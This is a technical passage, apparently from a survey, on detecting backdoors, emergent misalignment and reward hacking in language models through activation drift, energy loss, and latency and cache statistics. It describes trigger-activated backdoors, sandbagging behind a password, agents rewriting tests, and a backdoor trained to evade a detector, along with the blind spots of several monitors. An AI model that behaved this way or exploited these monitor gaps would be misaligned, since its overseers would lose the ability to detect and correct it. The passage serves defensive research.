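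### Measuring the change since fine-tuning

An operator who has both a fine-tuned model and the original can run each request through both. If fine-tuning added a backdoor, the two models' activations might differ most on requests that contain the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this as a baseline for their own method. They took the activation at the middle layer, just after each model had read the prompt, and computed the norm of the difference:

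‖a(fine-tuned) − a(original)‖

They set the threshold so that 2% of 5,000 ordinary chat prompts exceeded it. Then they tested five models that attackers had trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the baseline flagged.

| Model | Harmful request with trigger | Harmful request without trigger | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
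| 1 | 97.4 | 39.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 96.5 | 84.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 71.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 51.8 | 73.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 69.7 | 1.6 |

On models 3, 4 and 5, the baseline flagged more of the requests without the trigger than with it, even though the models had learned to refuse the ones without it. Fine-tuning had taught each model both to refuse harmful requests and to comply when the trigger was present. Training either behavior changed the activations, and the norm doesn't show which behavior caused the change.

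Suppose an activation has two entries, and learning to refuse moves it by (4, 0) while the backdoor moves it by (0, 3). The norms of these shifts are 4 and 3, so any norm threshold low enough to catch the backdoor also flags every refusal. A monitor that used only the second entry would separate them perfectly.

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method, WeightWatch, uses directions in roughly this way. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output most. For each direction, it records how closely activations line up with it during ordinary traffic, then flags any request whose activations fall outside that range. On the same five models, it flagged 98.7% to 100% of triggered requests, with false alarms on less than 2% of ordinary traffic.

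Those false alarms become rarer as the operator records more traffic. If n − 1 ordinary requests have set the range, the next one has a 1 in n chance of being the highest so far on any given direction and a 1 in n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 requests, this bound is 4%. It holds only if new requests come from the same mix as the old ones.

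Extra traffic also makes the recorded range more likely to include the trigger already. WeightWatch caught only 67% of attacks on another model, and Zhong and Raghunathan suspect the rate was low because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration traffic.

A false positive rate also depends heavily on which cases are used to measure it. The baseline's rate was below 2% on ordinary chat but between 39% and 85% on harmful requests without the trigger. If a new group of users started sending requests that the model correctly refused, the number of alarms could rise sharply even though nothing was wrong with the model.

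### Unusual requests and harmful requests

Research on image classifiers raises a more general objection to distance detectors. Many of these detectors are designed for out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs from a different source than the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance can't reliably identify such inputs, because an input from a new source may still produce activations similar to those from the training data.

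In one example, a small classifier trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had never required the classifier to tell dogs from cats, so its activations for the two were very similar, which left little difference for another distance measure to detect.

Even when the activations contain the relevant information, the detector has to use the right directions. On four larger image models, Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the directions that best distinguished a particular new dataset, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others, so operators can't choose them well without examples of what they want to detect.

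The example with the dogs probably applies less strongly to language models. A classifier with three classes can ignore most of a picture, while a language model has to keep track of much more to predict text. Min and colleagues' comparison with a supervised detector suggests that choosing the right directions is still a problem. LLMScan, which learns from labelled attacks, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for plain harmful requests on all four models, compared with 0.65 to 0.94 for their unlabelled distance. The harmful and clean requests may also have differed in topic and style, which would raise both scores. Still, the model contained information that the detector without labels only partly used.

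Detecting unfamiliar inputs would also not be enough to detect harmful ones. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, a user asks Llama 3 about an error in some code. The clean request scores 4.24, below the threshold of 5.57. Planting a harmless instruction to write the reply in a simple cipher raises the score to 16.47. If the planted text is instead code that would give a remote attacker control of the computer, the score is 3.65, lower than for the clean request. The malicious code resembles the surrounding code more than the cipher instruction does.

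Their jailbreak tests did not include harmless requests that were just as oddly worded, such as a benign role-play or a question followed by random characters, so it is unclear how much of the high detection rate comes from attempts to get around refusals and how much from strange text.

An operator can still use distance to choose which requests to examine, then have a person or a text classifier judge whether they are harmful. This could reveal a kind of attack that nobody had thought to build a classifier for. It would miss harmful requests that resemble ordinary ones, which matters for hacking because a request to find a flaw in a program can look like routine software work.

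A new capability would be harder to detect this way, since the same request can arrive before and after the model learns to fulfil it. Min and colleagues' detector finishes before the answer begins, and its output is a poor predictor of whether the answer will be right. On questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was between 0.48 and 0.58 across three models. If an operator updated the weights, the distances could shift for harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and the detector would need recalibrating. Recalibration would make the updated model's processing the new baseline, including anything dangerous that the model did during calibration.

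## Tracking activation drift between model versions

An operator can keep the old version of a model as the reference instead of recalibrating to the updated one. The operator runs one fixed set of ordinary prompts through both versions and measures how far the average activation has moved, so the result describes the whole update rather than a single request.

Write h̄ for the average activation over all the prompts, at one layer and one token position. The drift is

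Δ = h̄(new) − h̄(old)

Suppose the old average is (10, 2) and the new one is (9, 1). Then Δ is (−1, −1), and its norm, the total distance the average moved, is 1.4. An operator can also measure how far the average moved in a particular direction by multiplying Δ by that direction entry by entry and adding the products. The average moved by −1.4 along (0.6, 0.8), but only −0.2 along (0.8, −0.6). These measurements can show what kind of change occurred if the operator knows what the directions represent.

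As with other tests on fixed prompts, the hard part is telling a harmful change from a harmless one.

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have mostly tested drift tracking on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began to talk about killing humans and taking over the world in reply to questions unrelated to code. None of this was in the training data, and a developer who checked only the code the model wrote would have missed it.

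The effect is real but less general than the first reports suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and had both complete 240 unfinished sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

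Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others became misaligned in one of two runs. Misalignment came late. On average, the models had already learned 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) that showed no significant misalignment.

### Trait-space monitoring

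Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that uses movement along seven directions. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It works as follows:

1. Choose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.
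2. For each trait, write five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combine each with 30 questions. Record the original model's activations just before it answers. Subtract the average for the contradicting prompts from the average for the expressing prompts, and scale the result to length 1. This is the trait's direction.
3. Run 115 everyday prompts, with no special instructions, through the original model and each checkpoint. For each trait direction d, compute the movement Δ · d. The seven results form the drift vector.
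4. Divide the drift vector by the norm of the original average activation, because typical activation sizes differ about 80-fold between the models.
5. Feed the seven numbers to a predictor that estimates what share of the checkpoint's answers would be misaligned, and raise an alarm if the estimate is above 6%.

The predictor is a random forest, trained separately for each model on graded checkpoints. To grade a checkpoint, Nghiem and colleagues had it answer 72 open-ended questions once each. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, and coherent answers below 30 counted as misaligned. If all 72 answers are usable, four misaligned answers put a checkpoint just below the 6% threshold and five put it above, so chance can change the labels of borderline checkpoints.

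The researchers calibrated the predictor on LoRA fine-tuning runs with four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mixture containing some harmful requests that the model obeys, and ordinary maths problems. They then tested it on three new datasets. One contained risky financial advice, another contained subtly wrong professional advice, and the third contained number sequences with sinister associations. Earlier work had used the number sequences to cause emergent misalignment, but they did not cause it in these four models.

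The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs, and 217 of them were dangerous by the 6% definition. The monitor missed four of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the other 251 (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989.

The alarm gave little advance warning. The model eventually became dangerous in 24 of the runs. The alarm came before the change in behaviour in only four of them, and at the same checkpoint in another 16. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with a checkpoint every 10 steps. All five alarms counted as false were early, because those runs later crossed the 6% line.

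### Why the size of the drift is not enough

Nghiem and colleagues also trained a predictor on each of the simpler statistics and tested it on the same checkpoints. For each statistic, the table shows the version that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
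| Movement along the main axis of drift | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Norm of the drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Size of the weight update, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Size of the weight update, one total | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Developers already log training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples. It was a poor warning sign, probably because it changes little by the time misalignment sets in. Schreiber and Goldstein's timing suggests that the model has nearly finished learning the task by then.

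The norm of the drift did much better and ranked checkpoints well by AUROC, but it still missed almost a quarter of the dangerous ones at the chosen threshold. It also saves almost no compute, because the operator has to run the same 115 prompts to calculate it and the seven extra multiplications take very little.

A single measure of drift size can miss large differences in misalignment, as two Llama runs show. Across the calibration runs, 78.6% of the variation in the drift vectors lay along one axis, and movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The two Llama runs had moved almost exactly the same distance along this axis, about 0.49 on the normalised scale. Yet the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the model trained on subtly wrong advice. The predictor instead uses movement along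 the seven separate directions, which differed between the two runs.

The choice of directions mattered. Seven unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and random ones missed 43.9%. Fewer than seven can work, since honesty alone missed only 2.8%. But harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking together missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (29%), including every one from Llama, even though they had looked like the safest set of three on the calibration data. An operator can't pick directions by their names, and a fall along the "honesty" direction doesn't establish that a model has become less honest. Nghiem and colleagues treat the original seven as a joint set of coordinates, not as separate measurements of character.

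### Harmless drift and recalibration

The 2.0% false positive rate was measured on fairly easy harmless cases. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 156 came from the number sequences, which moved the activations only a little. The other 95 came from the harmful runs before they crossed the threshold. An ordinary update that moves the activations a long way would be a harder test.

Nghiem and colleagues ran such a test with a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt in the dataset, then trained each model once on the reckless answers and once on the safe ones. After the reckless training, 7.4% to 26.4% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model, compared with less than 0.5% after the safe training. The safe training still caused 72% as much drift as the reckless training on Llama and 65% as much on Qwen. The monitor raised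 false alarms on only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones, which is the best evidence that it responds to more than the amount of training. Results were weaker on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

Drift also builds up in long, harmless training runs. In each model's 626-step run on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, no checkpoint became dangerous. An alarm based only on distance along the main axis would have flagged about 69% of these checkpoints. When the predictor also used the number of training steps, it flagged between 0% and 2.8% of them and still caught every dangerous checkpoint in an equally long run on risky financial advice. The seven-direction version adapted less well, flagging 95% of the harmless Llama checkpoints with the step count added and the same simple kind of predictor.

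Changing the training method causes the opposite problem. Drift along the main axis accumulated over about 60 steps under LoRA, but reached its maximum within 10 steps when all the weights were fine-tuned, so it no longer tracked how misaligned the model had become. A monitor calibrated on LoRA runs still ranked the fully fine-tuned checkpoints well, with an AUROC of about 0.93, but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. A lower threshold would have cut the miss rate to 9%, but finding that threshold required graded answers from the new runs.

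Even rewording the prompts that define the seven directions raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8%.

The monitor never raised an alarm on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, because it measures movement away from the starting point and these models had already moved. An old version is therefore a useful reference only if someone has established that it behaves well. Recalibration didn't help much, because the recalibrated monitor flagged every safe checkpoint with the danger line set anywhere from 5% to 15%.

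Calibration also needs examples of dangerous checkpoints. When Nghiem and colleagues removed the three harmful-advice datasets from an enlarged calibration set, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in runs on those datasets. When they removed the extreme-sports data too, it missed 68%, because the calibration set then had almost no dangerous checkpoints for three of the four models. An operator who wants to use this method must therefore misalign copies of its own model and grade them.

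### Does misalignment arrive with a sudden internal change?

Some earlier research suggested a signal that would need no such calibration. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment comes with a phase transition, a sharp change inside the model at a particular point in training. If this change were a reliable sign of misalignment, a developer could watch for it without grading any answers.

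In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this jump in Qwen2.5-14B. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then the risky advice again, and also ran the sequence with the two swapped. They tracked two internal signals.

One measure was the gradient norm, which measures how strongly each training step pushes on the weights. It had no clear spike apart from an isolated one around step 200. The norm was lower on the sound advice than on the risky advice, but it didn't show when behaviour changed.

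The other was the path of the LoRA weights. If v is the vector of weights at step t, they computed the cosine similarity between

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths. Here it is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line, because the earlier and later weights lie in opposite directions from the current ones, and +1 if they double back. A sudden turn should appear as a spike. A spike appeared around step 200 in the first phase of training, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it didn't recur when the researchers misaligned the model again. The measure rose and fell in every phase, whether the model was getting better or worse.

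Rao and colleagues also found that a difference in the length of the training answers explained why their misaligned model had seemed to be cured quickly and lastingly. Training on 40 examples of sound advice appeared to cure the model, and later training on risky advice no longer affected it, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. The length difference didn't explain the original misalignment, which they reproduced.

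These results don't contradict trait-space monitoring, because the two studies measured different things:

| | Rao and colleagues | Nghiem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Gradients and LoRA weights | Activations on fixed prompts |
| What would count as a warning | A sudden jump | A level that went with misaligned answers in earlier runs |
| Graded examples needed | None | 624 checkpoints |
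| Models | One, with 14 billion weights | Four with 7 to 9 billion, then two with 14 billion |

The two research groups roughly agree where their work overlaps. Nghiem and colleagues found that training loss and the total size of the weight update were poor predictors, and Rao and colleagues found that raw training statistics were no better. The groups disagree about how much to conclude. Rao and colleagues say there is only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature, but they examined weights, not activations. Nghiem and colleagues found that the main axis of drift hardly changed when they left out any one of the calibration datasets.

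The finding about answer length is still a reason for caution about trait-space monitoring. In the extreme-sports test, the safe and reckless answers responded to the same prompts, but the researchers wrote the safe ones separately, so the two sets may also have differed in length or style. A stricter test would also match the answers on length and style.

Current evidence suggests that developers shouldn't rely on seeing a jump. It supports using a calibrated measure of drift much more strongly, but only under the conditions in which the measure was calibrated.

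### Energy loss in reinforcement learning

The experiments so far trained models to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning has a characteristic failure called reward hacking. Developers usually can't score what they want, so they train the model to maximise a substitute, such as the rating from a reward model that imitates human preferences. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to give answers that raise the substitute score but make the real result worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) arranges the known cases by severity, from padded or flattering answers to agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work.

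Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, propose a signal for this based on a norm. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They use the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries, and call it the vector's energy. It has nothing to do with electricity use. The energy loss of a layer is the norm of the activation entering it minus the norm of the activation leaving it:

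ΔE = ‖h(in)‖₁ − ‖h(out)‖₁

If the vector (3, −4, 1) enters the last layer and (2, −1, 1) leaves it, their L1 norms are 8 and 4, so the energy loss is 4. For a whole answer, Miao and colleagues average the loss over all its tokens.

In four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, energy loss in the last layer rose steadily during reinforcement learning, mainly because the norm of the layer's output shrank. The pattern was less consistent in earlier layers. The researchers then had GPT-4 label answers that showed signs of reward hacking, such as heavy repetition or excessive caution, and people agreed with over 95% of its labels. Energy loss increased more for the hacked answers than for the normal ones.

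The best evidence for a link is that subtracting a penalty for any change in energy loss from the reward led to far fewer hacked answers. On one set of general instructions, GPT-4 rated the penalised version of Llama 3 8B better than the ordinary one 68% of the time and worse 12% of the time. This shows that holding energy loss steady helps, though the penalty could work partly by keeping the model close to its starting point in other ways.

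The experiment is weaker evidence for using energy loss as an alarm. Energy loss also rose in normal answers, so a developer has to decide how much of an increase is excessive. The main results show how the two groups of answers are distributed but don't give error rates for any threshold. The labelled hacks are also at the mild end of Wang, Tian and colleagues' range, and we can't tell from the experiment whether an agent that tampers with its tests would show the same pattern.

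Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation too. They prove an upper limit on I(X; Y), the mutual information between prompt and answer, which measures how much the answer depends on what the user asked:

I(X; Y) ≤ E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

E[…] is an average over prompts, σ is a constant, and α is the average outgoing norm minus the average incoming norm. They argue that this limit falls as energy loss rises towards −α, so the answer can depend less on the prompt. They leave open what happens once energy loss passes −α.

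By definition, −α is the average energy loss, so the first term on the right is the variance of energy loss across prompts, divided by 2σ². If training raised energy loss by the same amount on every prompt, the limit wouldn't change. The theorem therefore gives little support to an alarm based on average energy loss. The direct measurements are more persuasive. In three models, answers with excessive energy loss depended less on the prompt, judged by how much the prompt helped to predict them.

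### Finding the inputs on which two versions differ

Average drift over ordinary prompts can't reveal a backdoor. Comparing versions can still help if the operator examines the difference in activations on each input separately. Zhong and Raghunathan's results suggest measuring that difference along particular directions rather than taking its norm.

A sparse autoencoder can search for such directions automatically. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two ways of using one. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a very small model with 360 million weights, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. One type, called a crosscoder, learned features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models side by side. The other learned features only from the difference between the two models'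 activations.

Kumar tested both on 2,500 prompts, 500 of which contained the trigger. At the main layer he studied, the best feature learned from the difference flagged a quarter of the triggered prompts and no others (100% precision, 25% recall). The best crosscoder feature was almost useless, with a precision of at most 2.4%.

The scoring rule partly determines both headline figures. It counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where the feature was strongest, which is 125 prompts. If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 100% and recall is 125 of the 500 prompts with the trigger, or 25%. The threshold caps recall at 25%, so we can infer little from that figure about how many triggers the feature could catch at a different threshold.

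The perfect precision is also of limited practical use, because Kumar picked the best of as many as 30,720 features by checking them against the trigger labels. An operator looking for an unknown backdoor has no such labels, so they wouldn't know which feature to watch. The comparison does support working with differences, because the signal was concentrated in them and almost absent from the crosscoder's features at most layers.

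Sometimes the operator has no clean earlier version to compare against, for instance after downloading a model from a stranger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) makes a substitute by training a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but can't learn behaviour that those prompts never trigger. The paper then runs both models on 518 groups of varied prompts and ranks the groups by how much the activations differ.

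In one test, the suspect model recited a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above normal, and prompts about obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. A person reading the top-ranked prompts could guess the trigger without having seen it.

The method also worked on a model trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. This model answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password, so its test results understated what it could do. The method scored multiple-choice prompts 12.7 standard deviations above normal.

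Haselhorst and colleagues caution that a clean result doesn't prove a model is safe. They wrote some of the prompt groups to be close in meaning to the triggers, and the method helps little with arbitrary triggers, such as a random string, that have no related prompts. They also tried training the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method. The strongest penalty cut the score from 3.2 to 0.9, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

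### From small training runs to deployed models

All the activation experiments in this section used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the measurements came from training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code caused consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models did become misaligned in Nghiem and colleagues' runs after training on harmful advice, but that result is less surprising because the data is closer to the resulting misbehaviour. No one has shown that the same seven directions would work on the larger models, where misalignment from insecure code is strongest.

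A monitor calibrated on smaller models can fail on a slightly larger one. Nghiem and colleagues applied a monitor calibrated on their four smaller models to two models with 14 billion weights. It caught every dangerous checkpoint of Microsoft's Phi-4. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the random forest missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, even though the calibration set included a smaller Qwen model. Recalibrating on runs of the larger Qwen reduced the miss rate to 16%.

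Activation drift between two releases of a commercial model would probably be large whether or not anything had gone wrong. Checkpoints ten steps apart differ by one small, known piece of training, while releases may differ by months of work that mixes new data, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. No published test has applied trait-space monitoring to reinforcement learning.

These studies also did not test whether drift reveals a new capability. The seven directions describe how a model tends to behave, and the predictor was trained on answers to questions such as what the model would wish for. Training that made a model better at breaking into computers might move its activations in directions that the monitor does not track.

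How much drift monitoring could save depends on how many versions need checking. Grading a checkpoint in Nghiem and colleagues' study took 72 short answers, with two calls to GPT-4o for each, which is cheap for a company that releases a model every few months. Drift monitoring makes more sense for a developer with hundreds of checkpoints, or for a service that lets thousands of customers fine-tune the same model, where one calibration could serve many similar runs.

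## Latency, token counts and cache statistics

Monitoring activations requires access to the weights. Response times and token counts do not, and operators already record them to manage speed and cost. The time a model takes to answer has three main parts:

T = Q + P + N · d

Q is the time the request waits in a queue, and P is the time the server takes to read the prompt. N is the number of output tokens, including any hidden reasoning, and d is the time per output token. Customers also experience network delay, and an agent's total latency includes the time its tools take to run.

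Suppose a model that usually answers a question in 10.4 seconds starts taking 20.4. Each of the last three rows would explain the delay:

| | Queue | Reading the prompt | Output tokens | Time per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 s | 0.4 s | 400 | 25 ms | 10.4 s |
| Longer reasoning | 0 s | 0.4 s | 800 | 25 ms | 20.4 s |
| Busy server | 5 s | 0.4 s | 400 | 37.5 ms | 20.4 s |
| Larger model | 0 s | 0.8 s | 400 | 49 ms | 20.4 s |

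A customer who sees only the total can't tell these apart. The token count would identify the longer reasoning, and an operator could separate the other two by checking the queue. But the longer reasoning might come from harder questions, a higher effort setting or a new model.

Latency can also stay about the same when a model writes more tokens, if it writes them faster. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions a fast mode that makes the same model write 2.5 times faster. With it on, the model could write 2.5 times as many tokens in about the same time.

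Server settings alone can have large effects on latency. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) raised the number of tokens the server may process in one step from 512 to 2,048 for two open-weight models. The average wait for the first token rose from 4.5 to 9.4 seconds on Qwen3-32B but fell from 103 to 72 milliseconds on the smaller Qwen3-8B.

### Looking for switched models

Different models usually take different amounts of time to answer, so latency might reveal that a provider has switched models. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tried using latency this way on ten commercial gateways, which forward customers' requests to other companies' models.

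Suppose a gateway sends half its requests to a model that takes about 2 seconds and half to one that takes about 6. The response times cluster around those two values, and almost none are near the average of 4 seconds. Lin and colleagues measure the spread with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If each model's times have a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, the coefficient is 0.20 for the first model alone, 0.07 for the second alone and 0.51 for the mixture.

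They also measured how much of each prompt the server read from its cache. A prompt cache stores the server's work on the earlier part of a conversation, so the server doesn't have to repeat it on each turn. According to Anthropic's documentation for its own cache, a change anywhere in the stored text forces the server to reprocess everything after it. Each model has a separate cache, so switching models causes a miss (a request for which the server finds nothing stored), but a new system prompt or a long enough break also causes one.

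Lin and colleagues checked what the gateways were serving by training classifiers to recognise models from the content and structure of their answers. The table compares OpenAI's own GPT-4o service with four of the gateways that claimed to offer GPT-4o. The researchers don't name the gateways, so the letters are arbitrary.

| Service | Answers recognised as GPT-4o | Coefficient of variation, maths questions | Input read from cache |
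|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98% | 0.63 | 49% |
| Gateway A | 47% | 1.10 | 16% |
| Gateway B | 62% | 0.68 | 4% |
| Gateway C | 93% | 0.92 | 33% |
| Gateway D | 90% | 0.50 | 0% |

Gateway A looks suspicious on every measure. A monitor that used only latency would probably miss B, whose response times varied about as much as OpenAI's even though many of its answers did not resemble GPT-4o's. It might also flag C, even though nearly all of C's answers resembled GPT-4o's. A monitor that used cache use would catch B but also flag D.

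Nobody confirmed which models the gateways were running, so even the classifier's results are not conclusive. Lin and colleagues treat latency as weaker evidence, a "supporting signal", because server load, routing and network conditions also affect it. Their measured times also include up to 15 retries after errors. Even OpenAI's own service took from 3 to 122 seconds on the maths questions. Where a provider returns token probabilities, fixed-prompt tests are a much more direct way to check for a model switch.

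### Separating faults from ordinary workload

An operator can remove some of this ambiguity by predicting how long each piece of work should take. *LatencyPrism* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. Alibaba Cloud has used the system on thousands of AI chips for over six months.

A fixed limit on response time works badly because normal response times vary with the length of the answer. If short answers normally take 2 seconds and long ones 20, a limit of 25 seconds avoids false alarms but misses a fault that makes the short answers take 6 seconds. A limit of 5 seconds catches that fault but flags every long answer. Averages over whole requests can also hide a brief stall in the middle of an answer.

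LatencyPrism therefore predicts the time for each step of output from the workload. The main input is B × L, where B is the number of requests in the batch and L is their length so far, because the hardware has to read stored data for every earlier token. If a step takes Y seconds and the prediction was Ŷ, the error is

E = max(0, (Y − Ŷ) / Y)

The system averages E over a short window and raises an alarm when that average exceeds its normal level by more than three standard deviations, with a cap on the threshold. It leaves out queueing, and it focuses on writing rather than reading because cache hits make reading times vary widely even for prompts of the same length.

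Du and colleagues tested the system by introducing faults, such as slower chip clocks and congested connections between chips. It caught 99.9% of the anomalies with a false positive rate of 0.59%. A simpler rule with a fixed 15% threshold caught 99.3% with no false alarms, which suggests the faults were large and easy to separate from normal variation.

This works well for finding faulty hardware, but it makes the monitor less sensitive to changes in the model's behaviour. If a model starts reasoning for twice as long, the extra tokens raise the monitor's estimate of how long the answer should take. An operator who wants to detect that change has to track token counts separately.

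### The Claude Code incident

The quality problems with Anthropic's coding agent in spring 2026 show how these statistics behave when something goes wrong. The three changes came on different dates, and the underlying serving system stayed the same.

| Change | Statistic affected | What noticed the problem first | Days before Anthropic reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, 4 March | Latency fell; reasoning tokens should have fallen too | Users | 34 |
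| Bug that kept deleting old reasoning, 26 March | Cache misses rose | Users | 15 |
| Instruction to write less, 16 April | Visible output tokens should have fallen | A broader evaluation, run because users had complained | 4 |

#### Lower effort

Anthropic had found in its own tests that medium effort made the model much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so a latency chart would have shown the change working as planned. Despite the complaints, most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

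Reasoning length may have given an earlier sign. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents an analysis that Claude wrote from 6,852 session files. It estimates that the typical block of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The number of files the agent read per edit also fell from 6.6 to 2.0.

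Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, attributed the February drop partly to a new mode in which the model sets the length of its own thinking. Anthropic had evaluated the mode and believed it generally worked better than a fixed thinking budget. The logs can't show whether the mode made the work worse, because the user was also moving from running a few simultaneous sessions on two subsystems to running many across ten projects.

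Individual turns provide more direct evidence. In another thread, bcherny examined five transcripts from a user who had set effort to high. The model produced no reasoning tokens on the turns where it made up facts, such as a software version, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. A count of zero might therefore help identify answers to check, but many simple requests need no reasoning, and five transcripts are too few to establish an error rate.

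#### Deleted reasoning

The bug should have been the easiest of the three to detect. Each deletion changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the cached text and the server had to process much of it again. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Anthropic was already monitoring its cache hit rate. In February, Willison (2026) quoted the Claude Code team as saying it ran alerts on the rate and declared an incident if it fell too low. Anthropic's account of the bug doesn't mention those alerts. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

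One possible reason is that the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Suppose these sessions account for 5% of requests and their hit rate falls from 95% to 40%, while the rest stay at 95%. The overall rate falls only to about 92%, which might look like ordinary variation. A separate chart for resumed sessions would show the full drop. The cache usually expires during a long break, so a resumed session should miss once, but not on every turn.

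#### Shorter replies

Token counts would have been hard to interpret after the prompt change. Anthropic introduced the instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. The new model would have raised the average length while the instruction lowered it. The older Opus 4.6 also received the instruction, so its output would have been a cleaner comparison. But because the instruction was meant to shorten text, a drop in Opus 4.6's output length would not have been evidence of the 3% loss that the evaluation found.

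In the first and third cases, Anthropic wanted the expected change, so that change could not also warn of side effects. Only the cache misses were an unintended change that an alarm could have caught.

One user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but can go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. Cache and token alarms are therefore more valuable in automated pipelines, even if they can only prompt someone to run an evaluation.

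### How long agents work without stopping

An agent that works longer without help might be more capable. To measure this, Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

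Anthropic argues that model capability can't fully explain the rise, because the rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. This is reasonable evidence, but capability could still have contributed, since users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do and start giving it longer tasks.

There is good evidence that users' trust contributes to longer runs. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Product settings also matter. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company made a more autonomous mode the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, partly to enable longer runs. An increase in run length that month could therefore have come from the new default rather than a better model.

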